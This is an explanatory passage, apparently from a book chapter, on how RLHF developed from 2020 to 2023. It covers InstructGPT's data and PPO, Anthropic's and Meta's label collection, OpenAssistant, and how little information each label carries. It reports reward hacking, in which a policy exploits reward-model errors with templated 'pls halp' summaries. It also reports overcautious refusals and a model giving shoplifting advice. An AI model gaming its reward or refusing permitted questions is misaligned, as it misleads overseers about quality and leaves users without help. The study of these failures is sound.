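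The policy at 250 nats wrote strange summaries. One Reddit user, aged 28, had asked whether it was too late to take up gymnastics. The policy's summary began "28yo dude stubbornly postponees start pursuing gymnastics hobby" and went on to complain about negative effects on his fitness. Summaries of quite different posts followed the same template. They described someone as stubborn, followed this with three question marks, and said something was "negatively effecting" something else. Many ended with "pls halp". They still conveyed the rough gist of each post. The reward model had evidently learned to associate some of these features with good summaries, and the policy found a combination that scored better than anything a person would write.

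Small errors in the reward model matter so much because the formula for the best policy multiplies a response's starting probability by $e^{r/\beta}$, and $r$ includes those errors. If the model scores a bad response 1 point too high, then at $\beta = 1$ the response becomes 2.7 times as likely as it should be, relative to the others. At $\beta = 0.05$, the value Stiennon and colleagues used for their final policies, the factor is $e^{20}$, or about 485 million. In practice, training stops well short of this optimum, but it moves the policy in that direction.

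Stiennon and colleagues found that when they optimised for ROUGE, quality also peaked and then fell, and it peaked sooner than with their reward models. Human labels therefore provided a better target, but optimising for it too far still reduced quality. Later researchers measured how the peak moves with the size of the reward model and the number of labels.

### How much more labels would help

Stiennon and colleagues measured how much additional labels improve a reward model's accuracy. They trained seven reward models, from 160 million to 13 billion parameters, on 8,000 to 64,000 comparisons, and tested how often each picked the summary the annotator preferred. Doubling the number of comparisons added about 1.1 percentage points of accuracy.

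At that rate, another 5 points would take $5/1.1 \approx 4.5$ doublings. That is about 23 times as much data, or 1.5 million comparisons instead of 64,832. At two minutes each, these comparisons would take one person about 50,000 hours, or 25 years of full-time work.

This extrapolation goes far beyond the measurements, which covered only three doublings, and the trend could flatten. The largest models already predicted an annotator's choice almost as accurately as another annotator could, and disagreement between people limits how predictable any one choice can be. The extrapolation also holds the size of the reward model fixed, although size had the larger effect, with each doubling of the parameters adding about 1.8 points. If that trend held, a reward model about seven times as large would gain the same 5 points with more computing but no additional labels.

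## 2022: InstructGPT and ChatGPT

The 2020 annotators judged only summaries, but for InstructGPT, OpenAI applied the same method to almost any request its customers might make of a language model. About 46% of the requests in the reward model's training data were for new text, such as a story or an advertisement. Another 12% were open questions, 11% were for ideas, and only 4% were for summaries. Ouyang and colleagues started from GPT-3 and trained versions with 1.3 billion, 6 billion and 175 billion parameters.

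### Three sets of prompts

Most of the prompts came from the Playground, a web page where customers could try OpenAI's models. A notice there warned them that OpenAI might train on their data. The team removed prompts with the same long opening, kept at most 200 from any one customer and filtered personal information out of the training set. At first, customers rarely sent GPT-3 plain instructions, so contractors wrote the first prompts.

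| Stage | Prompts from contractors | Prompts from customers | Total | Human work per prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning | 11,295 | 1,430 | 12,725 | Write a response |
| Reward model | 6,623 | 26,584 | 33,207 | Rank 4 to 9 responses |
| Reinforcement learning | 0 | 31,144 | 31,144 | None |

The written responses were short, averaging 38 tokens for contractors' prompts and 88 for customers' prompts. There were fewer separate tasks than the 12,725 training examples, because the team built several examples from some instructions by attaching different sets of solved cases. The team trained the supervised model on this data for 16 passes. After the first pass, its predictions on held-out responses got worse, the usual sign of overfitting, but annotators' ratings of its output kept improving.

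The last stage used no human labels. The policy generated 256,000 responses, about eight for each prompt, and the reward model scored every one.

### The contractors

OpenAI hired about 40 people through Scale AI and the freelance marketplace Upwork. Some customer prompts touched on sensitive subjects, so OpenAI screened candidates for their ability to notice this. Candidates flagged sensitive text and ranked responses, and the researchers compared the flags and rankings with their own. Candidates also wrote responses to delicate prompts, which the researchers graded from 1 to 7. Finally, they named the topics and cultural groups for which they felt able to recognise offensive speech. The rough cutoffs were 75% agreement with the researchers and a grade of 6.

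Nineteen contractors answered an anonymous survey. Of these, 22% were Filipino, 22% Bangladeshi and 17% American, and about three quarters were under 35. Seventeen of the 19 agreed that the pay was fair. A later article in The News International about Alexej Savreux, an annotator thanked by name in the InstructGPT paper, reported that OpenAI's contractors earned $15 an hour or more, without benefits.

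Ouyang and colleagues kept the group of labelers to 40 people so that they could talk to all of them, and answered their questions in a shared chat room. They acknowledge that the resulting model reflects the preferences of these labelers, of the researchers who wrote their instructions and of the customers who supplied the prompts. None of these groups represents everyone who would use the model.

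### Ranking four to nine responses

For each prompt in the second stage, a contractor saw between four and nine responses. The contractor rated each from 1 to 7, answered yes-or-no questions about it (for example, whether it gave harmful advice) and then ranked them all. Contractors could rank responses as tied, but the team dropped tied pairs from training.

A ranking of $K$ responses contains $K(K-1)/2$ pairs, which is 6 pairs for four responses and 36 for nine. The 33,207 rankings therefore gave roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs, minus ties. Ranking saves reading time because a labeler reads only nine responses to produce 36 pairs, instead of the 72 they would read if they judged each pair separately.

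The pairs in a ranking are not independent, however. If a contractor puts A above B and B above C, then A is also above C. In a ranking of nine responses, the eight comparisons between neighbours determine the other 28 pairs.

At first the team shuffled all the pairs into one dataset, and the reward model overfitted in a single pass. Each response in a ranking of nine belongs to eight pairs. Shuffling scattered those pairs, so the model could be updated on the same response as many as eight times in one pass. Reward models tend to overfit when they are trained on the same data more than once, and this one could lower its loss by memorising individual responses instead of learning what made some better than others.

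The solution was to keep all the pairs from one prompt together as a single training example and average their Bradley-Terry losses. For a ranking of nine responses, the reward model processed each response once, and the 36 differences between the nine scores were all used in a single update. Because the losses were averaged, a ranking of nine carried no more weight than a ranking of four. A batch held 64 prompts and up to 2,304 pairs. Accuracy on held-out data improved greatly, and training took less computation. A dataset's size in pairs can be misleading, because a million pairs from 33,000 rankings contain much less human judgement than a million separate choices.

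The 2020 results had suggested that a larger reward model would be more accurate without more labels. Ouyang and colleagues nevertheless used one 6-billion-parameter reward model for policies of every size. A 175-billion-parameter version could reach a lower loss, but its training was less stable, and reinforcement learning with it would have required far more compute.

To see whether the reward model had learned only the tastes of particular annotators, the team divided them into five groups, trained on four and tested on the fifth. The model predicted the unseen group's choices with 69.6% accuracy, compared with 72.4% for the groups it had trained on. The annotators agreed with each other 72.6% of the time, so the model predicted a choice about as well as another annotator would have. Most comparisons still had only one annotator because of cost.

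### Proximal policy optimization

REINFORCE makes one update from each batch of responses and then needs new ones. Large models generate responses slowly, one token at a time, so making several updates from the same batch would be more efficient. But after the first update, the policy is no longer the one that generated the responses. Schulman, Wolski and colleagues (2017), in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms*, found that repeated plain policy gradient steps on the same batch often changed the policy enough to ruin it. They designed PPO, originally for simulated robots and Atari games, to make such reuse safer.

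In each round of InstructGPT's PPO training, the policy generated 512 responses and the reward model scored them. The training program calculated an advantage for every token, split the batch at random into eight parts, and updated the policy once on each part. Training ran for 500 rounds, for a total of 256,000 responses.

**Reward for each token.** The reward model's score arrives only with the token that ends the response. The KL penalty applies to every token:

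$$r_t = -\beta \log \frac{\pi(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\rho(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})} \quad \text{plus } r(x,y) \text{ at the last token}$$

As before, $\rho$ is the frozen supervised model. With InstructGPT's $\beta$ of 0.02, a token that is 10% more likely than under $\rho$ gets a penalty of only 0.0019. If all 200 tokens of a response are 10% more likely, the whole response is about 190 million times as likely as under $\rho$, and the penalties add up to 0.38. The team tried different values of $\beta$, and annotators gave the best ratings at around 0.01 to 0.02. Values of 0 and 2 both worked poorly.

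**Value function and advantage.** Let $V_t$ be the value network's estimate, just before token $t$, of the total reward still to come. In its simplest form, which *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (2024) uses to explain the method, a token's advantage is the reward that actually followed minus $V_t$. InstructGPT used generalized advantage estimation, which starts from the surprise at each token and adds up the later surprises with shrinking weights:

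$$\delta_t = r_t + V_{t+1} - V_t, \qquad A_t = \delta_t + \lambda\,\delta_{t+1} + \lambda^2\,\delta_{t+2} + \dots$$

If the value network is perfect and there is no KL penalty, "Paris" in the earlier response "Sure! The capital of France is Paris." has a surprise of 0.4, as calculated earlier, and every other token has a surprise of zero. "Sure" comes seven tokens before "Paris", so its advantage is $0.4\lambda^7$. This is 0.4 at $\lambda = 1$ and zero at $\lambda = 0$. At $\lambda = 0.97$, the default in the code for OpenAI's tutorial page *Proximal Policy Optimization*, it is 0.32. A lower $\lambda$ therefore assigns credit more precisely if the value network is good.

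The value network for InstructGPT was another model with 6 billion parameters. It started as a copy of the reward model, so it could already score finished responses but had to learn to score unfinished ones. In many other systems, according to the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), the value function is just a small extra output layer on the policy. For the largest InstructGPT, the policy, the frozen model it started from, the reward model and the value network had 362 billion parameters in total. With a full-size reward model and value network, they would have had 700 billion.

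**Clipping.** PPO compares each token's current probability with its probability when the policy wrote the response:

$$w_t = \frac{\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}{\pi_{\text{old}}(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})}$$

The trainer then maximises the average over tokens of

$$\min\big(w_t A_t,\ \text{clip}(w_t,\, 1-\epsilon,\, 1+\epsilon)\, A_t\big)$$

The clip function replaces any ratio below $1-\epsilon$ or above $1+\epsilon$ with the nearer limit. InstructGPT used $\epsilon = 0.2$, so the limits were 0.8 and 1.2. The table shows this calculation for the two answers from the earlier example, where "Paris" had an advantage of 0.4 and "Lyon" had one of −0.6.

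| Token | Probability when written | Probability now | Ratio | Unclipped term | Clipped term | Minimum | Does this token still push the policy? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris | 0.60 | 0.66 | 1.1 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.44 | Yes, up |
| Paris | 0.60 | 0.78 | 1.3 | 0.52 | 0.48 | 0.48 | No |
| Paris | 0.60 | 0.42 | 0.7 | 0.28 | 0.32 | 0.28 | Yes, up |
| Lyon | 0.40 | 0.28 | 0.7 | −0.42 | −0.48 | −0.48 | No |
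| Lyon | 0.40 | 0.52 | 1.3 | −0.78 | −0.72 | −0.78 | Yes, down |

In the second row, the probability of "Paris" has passed 0.72, which is 1.2 times its original value. Raising it further would leave the minimum at 0.48, so the gradient for this token is zero. In the third row, updates from other responses have made "Paris" less likely by accident. The minimum is now the unclipped term, so the token keeps its full gradient and its probability can rise again.

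The limits are relative to each token's starting probability. If a token started at 0.01, clipping stops encouraging increases beyond 0.012, while a token that started at 0.9 can never reach its upper limit of 1.08. Liu (2026) describes clipping as removing the incentive to go further without imposing a constraint. Updates for other tokens can still push a probability past the limit. OpenAI's teaching code therefore also stops updating on a batch if the policy has moved too far from the one that generated it.

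Schulman and colleagues tested clipping on seven simulated robotics tasks, with scores scaled so that a random policy got 0 and the best result got 1. PPO averaged 0.82 with $\epsilon = 0.2$. Without clipping or any other restraint it averaged −0.39, mainly because of a very low score on one task. Clipping probably did less for InstructGPT, which used each response for only one update per round. The first of the eight updates in a round always has a ratio of exactly 1, so clipping has no effect on it. As Lambert notes, clipping never applies if a trainer makes just one update before collecting new responses.

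Clipping also can't replace the KL penalty, because $\pi_{\text{old}}$ is updated every round. If a token's probability grew by 20% per round, it could go from 0.01 to more than 0.5 in 22 rounds, and InstructGPT was trained for 500 rounds. The KL penalty always compares the policy with the same supervised model.

### The alignment tax

In the first experiments, reinforcement learning made the models better at following customers' instructions but worse on several standard tests of reading and translation. Ouyang and colleagues call this loss an alignment tax. They were concerned that developers who need those abilities would have a reason to keep using the original model.

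Their remedy was to continue some pretraining during reinforcement learning. With $R(x,y)$ for the reward after the KL penalty and $z$ for a piece of text from GPT-3's pretraining data, the policy now maximised

$$\mathbb{E}\big[R(x,y)\big] + c\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi(z)\big]$$

The weight $c$ was 27.8. The policy also trained on eight pretraining examples for every response it wrote, which doubled the training time. The name InstructGPT normally refers to the models trained this way. The table gives scores for the 175-billion-parameter models with a few solved examples in the prompt.

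| Test | GPT-3 | Supervised model | PPO alone | PPO with pretraining text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SQuAD v2 (questions about a passage) | 69.8 | 65.9 | 52.0 | 69.9 |
| DROP (reasoning about a passage) | 35.3 | 35.9 | 27.8 | 33.3 |
| French to English translation | 39.9 | 35.1 | 26.6 | 36.8 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a plausible continuation) | 79.1 | 74.1 | 75.9 | 82.0 |

Adding pretraining text to PPO recovered less of the lost performance when the prompt had no solved examples. On DROP without examples, GPT-3 scored 27.5, PPO alone scored 13.1, and PPO with pretraining text scored 15.2. The supervised model scored 15.8, so most of the loss could occur without reinforcement learning.

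A stronger KL penalty did not work as a substitute. On the smallest model, the team raised $\beta$ to 100 times its usual value, which sharply lowered the reward and still did not restore the test scores. This is probably because the penalty covers only the policy's responses to customers' prompts, and few of those prompts resemble a reading test. The pretraining term acts directly on general text, so using it requires access to such text. OpenAI had GPT-3's original data, but a developer who has only downloaded a model's parameters would have to find a replacement.

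### What the labels achieved

Ouyang and colleagues tested the models on prompts from customers whose data they had not used in training. Annotators preferred the 1.3-billion-parameter InstructGPT to the original GPT-3, which had more than 100 times as many parameters. They preferred the 175-billion-parameter InstructGPT to GPT-3 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3's prompt began with examples of following instructions. New annotators, who had produced no training data and had not taken the screening test, favoured InstructGPT at about the same rates.

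The kind of data mattered more than the amount. The team also fine-tuned GPT-3 on about a million examples from each of two public collections of language tasks, FLAN and T0. Both models did slightly worse than the supervised model trained on fewer than 13,000 demonstrations. InstructGPT beat the FLAN model 78% of the time and the T0 model 79% of the time. The public collections consist largely of tasks that a program can grade, such as classification and question answering, but such tasks made up only about 18% of what customers wanted.

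InstructGPT also beat the supervised model of the same size 73% of the time, so the rankings and reinforcement learning clearly improved on supervised training alone. But as in 2020, nobody tested whether contractors could have achieved as much by spending the same hours writing more demonstrations.

InstructGPT made up information 21% of the time on tasks where the response should use only the text supplied, compared with 41% for GPT-3. It produced about 25% less toxic text when the prompt asked for respectful language, but was no less biased. Some of its faults probably came from the labels. When asked what happens if someone fires a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that nobody could accurately predict the result. The team suspected that the reward model had learned this from labels by annotators who were told to reward humility about what one knows. Annotators had also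 put helpfulness first when labelling the training data, and the model gave detailed advice on stealing from a grocery store.

InstructGPT's training carried over to some tasks that the labels hardly covered. More than 96% of the data was in English, yet the model could write a French story about a time-travelling frog and answer questions about code. When given a similar request in Swedish, it answered mostly in English. Such generalisation reduces the need for labels, and Ouyang and colleagues considered it important because having people supervise every task would be too expensive.

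### The cost relative to pretraining

Pretraining GPT-3 took 3,640 petaflop/s-days, each equal to a day of computing at $10^{15}$ operations per second. Supervised fine-tuning of the largest model took 4.9 petaflop/s-days, and reinforcement learning took 60, or about 1.6% of pretraining. OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022) puts the total at under 2% of the computation and data used in pretraining, and argues that so little training mostly "unlocks" abilities GPT-3 already had.

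Ouyang and colleagues concluded that alignment was cheap relative to pretraining. They thought spending more on alignment was a better investment for their customers' tasks than training larger models. Their results support this for a company that, like OpenAI, also had to pay for pretraining.

For a university group or small company that starts from a free pretrained model, fine-tuning is the entire training bill, so its absolute cost is what matters. Much of that cost stays the same for a smaller model, because all three sizes of InstructGPT relied on the same human rankings. A smaller model does need less computation. If computation fell in proportion to the policy's size, reinforcement learning for the 1.3-billion-parameter model would take about 0.45 petaflop/s-days instead of 60. The real saving would be smaller, because the reward model and value network kept their 6 billion parameters.

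The 1.6% excludes the human work, which the team described only as part of a total far below the cost of GPT-3. If rating and ranking the responses to one prompt took five minutes, which is a guess, the 33,207 training rankings would take about 2,800 hours and cost about $41,500 at $15 an hour. The project also needed demonstrations, rankings for another 17,887 validation prompts, screening of labelers, and researchers to supervise the work. These costs were small next to pretraining for OpenAI, but they could be the largest expense for a group with a free model and a few graphics processors.

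### From InstructGPT to ChatGPT

OpenAI trained the InstructGPT models it offered to customers on the same human feedback as the models in the paper, but with a "slightly different" method, according to a footnote in its announcement. *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a post on LessWrong, identifies two of the customer models, text-davinci-001 and text-davinci-002, and concludes that the method was apparently not RLHF in the technical sense.

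OpenAI trained ChatGPT with RLHF. In its launch statement, OpenAI (2022) called ChatGPT a sibling of InstructGPT, trained with the same methods: supervised fine-tuning, a reward model built from rankings, and PPO. The base model was newer, from the GPT-3.5 series, which finished training in early 2022. The other differences were in how OpenAI collected the data.

For the demonstrations, people OpenAI called AI trainers wrote whole conversations, playing both the user and the assistant. They could use suggestions written by a model, so the demonstrations were no longer purely human work. OpenAI mixed these conversations with the InstructGPT data, which it had converted into dialogue form. For the rankings, trainers chatted with the model. OpenAI picked one of the model's messages at random, sampled several alternatives and had trainers rank them. It ran this process several times. The statement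 does not give the number of trainers, conversations or rankings.

OpenAI traced some of ChatGPT's faults to this training. The model was often too wordy, partly because trainers preferred longer answers that looked more thorough, just as annotators in 2020 had preferred longer summaries. It also sometimes gave wrong answers that sounded plausible. There was no source of truth to check answers against during reinforcement learning, and training the model to be more cautious made it decline questions it could answer correctly. Demonstrations could also mislead the model, because trainers wrote them from their own knowledge, but the ideal answer depends on what the model has learned.

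## 2022 and 2023: from thousands of comparisons to millions

OpenAI did not publish the number of labels behind ChatGPT, but two other companies published theirs for similar assistants. Anthropic collected about 162,000 comparisons for an assistant it described in April 2022. Meta collected about 1.4 million for Llama 2-Chat, which it released in July 2023. Both companies kept collecting labels on newer models because, as the policy improved, its responses became unlike the ones annotators had judged earlier.

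### Anthropic's chat interface

Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, had annotators chat with models, mostly ones with 52 billion parameters. An annotator typed a message, such as a question or a request to edit a document. The interface showed two responses, the annotator picked the more helpful and honest one, and the conversation continued from there. A typical conversation produced about four comparisons. Lambert mentions that, for this kind of setup, it is an open question whether the person who writes a prompt should also judge the responses, since people may favour responses that flatter them.

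For harmlessness, annotators tried to provoke bad behaviour, for example by asking for help with a bank robbery, and picked the more harmful response. This exposed many weaknesses but produced poor training data. The model could learn from the labels what to avoid, but not how to reply thoughtfully to a harmful request later in a conversation. Some early policies recommended therapy to any user who expressed the slightest displeasure. The team partly fixed this by using more helpfulness prompts in reinforcement learning, and advised others to have annotators pick the better response in both the helpfulness and harmlessness tasks.

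Most annotators came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small paid tasks, and others from Upwork. At first, about 20 people on Mechanical Turk produced roughly 80% of the data. The team later gave its priority tasks to about 30 regular workers, chosen by spot-checking their writing. Unlike OpenAI, it did not test whether they agreed with the researchers. Bai and colleagues guessed that people who wrote well would also judge well, and that a large, varied dataset would be as useful as a smaller one with stricter checks.

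Annotators agreed with researchers only about 63% of the time, compared with 77% in OpenAI's 2020 summary project. Yet on a sample of about 320 comparisons, the largest reward model agreed with the researchers slightly more often than the annotators did. This is probably because a reward model learns what many annotators' choices have in common, so some of their individual mistakes cancel out. This doesn't remove mistakes that annotators share, though. For instance, they often preferred responses with web links that didn't work, although the instructions warned them about invented websites.

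### What the weekly cycle gained

Anthropic collected its comparisons in three stages, each with better responses than the last. In the first stage, the responses came from a model trained to behave as if its prompt always contained example conversations with a good assistant. Anthropic used this training instead of the thousands of human-written demonstrations that OpenAI had used for InstructGPT. In the second stage, the model usually wrote 16 candidates for each response and the reward model picked the best, a technique called rejection sampling. In the third stage, annotators compared responses from models trained with reinforcement learning.

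| Source of the responses | Helpfulness comparisons | Harmlessness comparisons | Final reward model's accuracy on this kind of data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 44,000 | 42,000 | 74% |
| Rejection sampling | 52,000 | 2,000 | 70% |
| Policies updated about weekly | 22,000 | None | 67% |

Accuracy fell from stage to stage because good responses are harder to tell apart than a good one and a bad one.

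An experiment with the data from the first two stages showed why the team needed the third. The researchers split the comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They then trained a policy against one reward model and scored its responses with the other. The two reward models' scores agreed until the policy had trained on about 150,000 samples. After that, the reward model used in training gave higher scores than the other, a sign of overoptimization. Bai and colleagues thought the cause was a shortage of comparisons between high-scoring responses.

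To get such comparisons, they trained the best policy they could and put it in the chat interface. They added the new labels to all the earlier ones, trained a new reward model and a new policy, and repeated this about once a week for five weeks. Reinforcement learning tends to make a policy's responses less varied, so annotators chatted with several versions of the policy at once.

The resulting assistant was clearly better than one trained without the weekly data, but it had also been trained on about 20% more labels and with better settings. The team therefore ran a controlled test, training one policy on the 44,000 helpfulness comparisons from the first stage and another on about 15,000 comparisons from each of the three stages. The total number of labels and the training settings were the same, and annotators clearly preferred the policy trained on the mixture.

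This is good evidence that labels on better responses are more useful, but it does not isolate the effect of the weekly cycle. A third of the mixture came from rejection sampling, which needs a reward model but no new policy. Bai and colleagues also suspected that their annotators had improved during the project, so the later labels may have been more careful. The cycle did not eliminate overoptimization either, since the policies' gains as judged by annotators still did not match the reward model's predictions.

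The team also saved human work on prompts. For reinforcement learning, it used 137,000 prompts from the comparison data and another 369,000 that a language model wrote when given about ten human examples. Policies learned about equally fast from both kinds.

### Llama 2's fourteen batches

At Meta, Touvron, Martin and colleagues (2023) first paid annotators to write demonstrations for *Llama 2*. They stopped after 27,540 because a check of 180 examples showed that the fine-tuned model's responses were often as good as the annotators'. They then moved the annotators to comparisons, arguing that a model that imitates people can write only as well as the best of them, while people can judge writing they could not have produced.

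Meta had annotators write a prompt, choose between two responses and mark their choice as significantly better, better, slightly better or negligibly better/unsure. It used pairs instead of the longer rankings OpenAI had used for InstructGPT because it wanted as many different prompts as possible.

The 1,418,091 comparisons arrived in 14 weekly batches. The first batch had 5,561 and the last had 249,356, more than Anthropic's entire dataset. Meta had hired more annotators, and they had become faster with practice. Responses averaged 234 tokens, or about 175 words. At 240 words per minute, just reading both responses in every comparison would take about 35,000 hours, or 17 years of full-time work. This estimate excludes the time spent writing prompts, reading the earlier conversation and choosing the better response.

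Before training each new version of Llama 2-Chat, Touvron and colleagues gathered comparisons of responses from the current version, because a reward model's accuracy "can quickly degrade" on kinds of responses it has not seen. They also included responses from the previous version, so they could use the same comparisons to check whether the model had improved.

As the models improved, annotators found their responses harder to compare, and the share of choices marked "negligibly better or unsure" rose sharply over the 14 batches. A reward model learns little from such choices. On held-out helpfulness comparisons, Meta's helpfulness reward model predicted 80.7% of the choices marked "significantly better" but only 54.7% of those marked "negligibly better or unsure", where guessing would give 50%. Its overall accuracy was 63.2%. InstructGPT's reward model had reached 72.4% with far fewer labels,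 but on different comparisons, and many of Meta's were between nearly equal responses.

Accuracy still rose as the batches accumulated and had not levelled off by the last one, so Touvron and colleagues expected more labels to raise it further. Larger reward models were also more accurate with the same data.

They also tried to get more out of each label by using the strength of the preference. They subtracted a margin $m$ from the gap between the two scores in the Bradley-Terry loss:

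$$\text{loss} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_w) - r(x,y_l) - m\big)$$

In one version, the margin $m$ was 1 for "significantly better", 2/3 for "better", 1/3 for "slightly better" and 0 for the weakest preferences. If the chosen response already scores 1 point higher, the loss without a margin is 0.31 and training widens the gap with a strength of 0.27. With a margin of 1, the loss is 0.69 and the strength is 0.50, so a clear preference pushes the scores further apart. Overall accuracy rose only slightly, from 62.5% to 63.0%.

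### Separate reward models and public data

Detailed instructions for making a bomb may be helpful to the person who asked, but they are unsafe. Meta therefore gave annotators separate guidelines for helpfulness and safety and trained a reward model for each. During reinforcement learning, Meta used the safety score if the prompt was risky or the response scored below 0.15 for safety, and the helpfulness score otherwise.

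The safety model was right on 64.5% of safety comparisons, and the helpfulness model on 62.8%. The difference was larger for clear-cut cases, where they were right 94.3% and 89.9% of the time, respectively. The safety model was right on only 56.2% of helpfulness comparisons, so it could not have replaced the helpfulness model.

Meta also used about 1.5 million public comparisons, including Anthropic's and OpenAI's. More than a million came from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange. The team used this data to train its first reward models before its own labels arrived. It kept the public data afterwards because it saw no harm in doing so and hoped the data would make the reward models harder to exploit.

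But public data was a poor substitute for Meta's own labels. A reward model from the volunteer project OpenAssistant predicted 67.7% of the choices in Anthropic's helpfulness data but only 53.8% in Meta's. Meta's helpfulness model also did worse on Meta's data than on Anthropic's, but its accuracy fell less, from 72.0% to 63.2%. Part of OpenAssistant's drop therefore came from harder comparisons, and part probably came from unfamiliar responses and annotators. OpenAssistant's reward model was also built on a much smaller language model than Meta's.

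In Meta's human evaluation, the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2-Chat won 36% of comparisons with ChatGPT, tied 31.5% and lost the remaining 32.5%. The roughly 4,000 prompts included no programming or reasoning tasks. The result shows that a second company could match ChatGPT in ordinary conversation with this method. It is unclear how many of the 1.4 million labels Meta needed, because the labels, the prompts and the training algorithm all changed between versions.

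### OpenAssistant's volunteers

Few other groups could pay for so much annotation. In *OpenAssistant Conversations*, Kilcher, von Rütte and colleagues (2023) tried to build a public alternative. More than 13,500 volunteers completed over 625,000 small tasks on a website. They wrote messages as the user or the assistant, rated other people's messages and ranked alternative replies. The website used points and leaderboards to encourage good work, and a "Trollboard" to help moderators find misbehaving users.

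The volunteers produced 461,292 quality ratings and 161,443 messages in 35 languages. Of the messages, 69,614 were assistant replies and about 5% were synthetic. The conversations branched wherever several people answered the same message. The project usually merged three people's rankings of the replies into one. Volunteers wrote so many opening prompts that the project used a lottery to choose which ones would continue. Of 66,497 conversations, 52,159 had only an opening prompt, and 10,968 were complete.

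The project fine-tuned several openly available models on this data. The table compares three of them with ChatGPT on three tests. The chat test gives each model an Elo rating based on a language model's judgments of its responses. The other two tests are OpenAI's collection of evaluations and a set of programming problems.

| Model | Chat rating | OpenAI's evaluations | Programming |
|---|---|---|---|
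| ChatGPT | 1110 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| LLaMA 30B, supervised fine-tuning | 979 | 0.52 | 0.20 |
| LLaMA 30B, RLHF | 1068 | 0.51 | 0.15 |
| Falcon 40B, supervised fine-tuning on the top-ranked conversations | 1192 | 0.26 | 0.09 |

One of the three models trained on volunteers' data beat ChatGPT at chat, but all three were far behind it on the other tests. The pretrained models also differed, so the scores do not measure the quality of the volunteers' data alone. A more informative comparison is between the two LLaMA models, where RLHF improved the chat rating but not the other scores. OpenAI, by contrast, had reported consistent gains for InstructGPT.

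Kilcher and colleagues suspected the reason was that the volunteers had ranked replies written by people, while the reward model had to score replies written by a language model. The project used these rankings because it was already collecting them for quality control. Anthropic and Meta had avoided the mismatch by collecting labels on their own models' responses.

### Could volunteers replace paid annotators?

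The volunteers wrote more than twice as many demonstrations of assistant replies as Meta had bought, although some pasted in text from ChatGPT, and moderators could not catch every case.

OpenAssistant did not settle whether volunteers can supply good preference labels. Their rankings might have trained a good reward model if they had ranked the right responses, and the project planned to try this. But a weekly cycle also requires deploying a new model each time and having enough people to judge it on schedule. Volunteers arrived in waves after popular videos about the project, and a small number of them did much of the work. In a survey, 89.1% of respondents were male, and the median age was 26. Paid annotators are not representative of the public either, but a company can choose whom to hire and which tasks to give them.

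Companies with a popular product can also get unpaid labels from their users, which a new developer doesn't have. OpenAI has sometimes shown ChatGPT users two responses and asked which they prefer. These choices can be noisy, and Lambert gives an example in which the two responses were nearly identical.

The table lists the main published datasets from these years. The counts are not all in the same unit, since a ranking covers more responses than a comparison and an OpenAssistant rating applies to a single message.

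| System | Human labels | Annotators | Collection method |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 style and summaries, 2019 (Ziegler and colleagues) | Up to 20,000 choices per style task, 60,000 per summary dataset | Scale AI workers | Best of four responses, offline and online |
| Reddit summaries, 2020 (Stiennon and colleagues) | 64,832 comparisons | About 80 contractors | Large batches between training runs |
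| InstructGPT, 2022 (Ouyang and colleagues) | 33,207 rankings | About 40 contractors | Rankings of four to nine responses |
| Anthropic's assistant, 2022 (Bai and colleagues) | About 162,000 comparisons | About 30 regular workers and a larger pool | Live chat in three stages, the last with weekly updates |
| OpenAssistant, 2023 (Kilcher and colleagues) | 461,292 ratings, plus rankings | More than 13,500 volunteers | Public website, with replies mostly written by people |
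| Llama 2-Chat, 2023 (Touvron and colleagues) | 1,418,091 comparisons | Paid annotators from outside vendors | 14 weekly batches on the latest models |

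## Why each human comparison teaches the model so little

Meta's reward models were still becoming more accurate after 1.4 million comparisons. They needed so many partly because each comparison contains at most one bit of information, and usually less than half a bit after allowing for annotators' mistakes. A comparison also doesn't show why one response was better, and it becomes less relevant as the policy changes.

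### Sampled responses and human labels

RLHF takes a lot of computing to sample responses from the policy for reinforcement learning, and a lot of human time to collect preference labels for the reward model. In their style experiments, Ziegler and colleagues trained the policy on 2 million sampled responses, using a reward model trained on 5,000 labels, or 400 responses per label.

"Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences" compared how many labels and how many sampled responses training needs, using a sentiment classifier in place of people. In one run, reinforcement learning received the classifier's score for every response. In other runs, the classifier only picked the best continuation from each of a limited number of sets, and a reward model learned from those picks. With 20,000 to 60,000 picks, the policy did nearly as well as with direct access to the scores, so it needed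 only 1% to 3% as many labels as sampled responses.

Sampling more responses cannot make up for missing human labels. A trained reward model is a fixed function, so using it to score another million responses adds no information about what people prefer. The extra samples only help fit the policy more closely to the existing scores, including the wrong ones.

### The information in one choice

A bit is the information in the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely beforehand. A choice between two responses therefore contains at most 1 bit, and a choice of the best of four responses contains at most 2 bits.

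Mistakes lower this figure. Suppose annotators share a preference between two responses, and each reports it correctly with probability $p$, independently of the others. Two annotators agree when both are right or both are wrong. In the InstructGPT project they agreed about 73% of the time, so

$$p^2 + (1-p)^2 = 0.73$$

which gives $p \approx 0.84$. The information that one label provides about the shared preference is

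$$1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p) \approx 0.36 \text{ bits}$$

The table repeats the calculation for other rates of agreement. The 63% is the rate at which Anthropic's annotators agreed with its researchers.

| Agreement between two people | Chance that each matches the shared preference | Information per label |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | 0 bits |
| 63% | 75% | 0.20 bits |
| 73% | 84% | 0.36 bits |
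| 82% | 90% | 0.53 bits |
| 100% | 100% | 1 bit |

At 0.36 bits each, the 64,832 comparisons from OpenAI's 2020 summary project contain about 3 kilobytes of information, although they took annotators thousands of hours. Even if annotators had made no mistakes, Meta's 1.4 million comparisons would contain only 177 kilobytes, less than a typical phone photo.

These figures also assume that the reward model initially gives both responses an equal chance of being preferred. If it already gives one response a 90% chance, and annotators are right 84% of the time, the label adds only 0.14 bits. Labels therefore become less informative as the reward model improves, unless developers find pairs for which it cannot yet predict the preferred response.

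### Rankings and written responses

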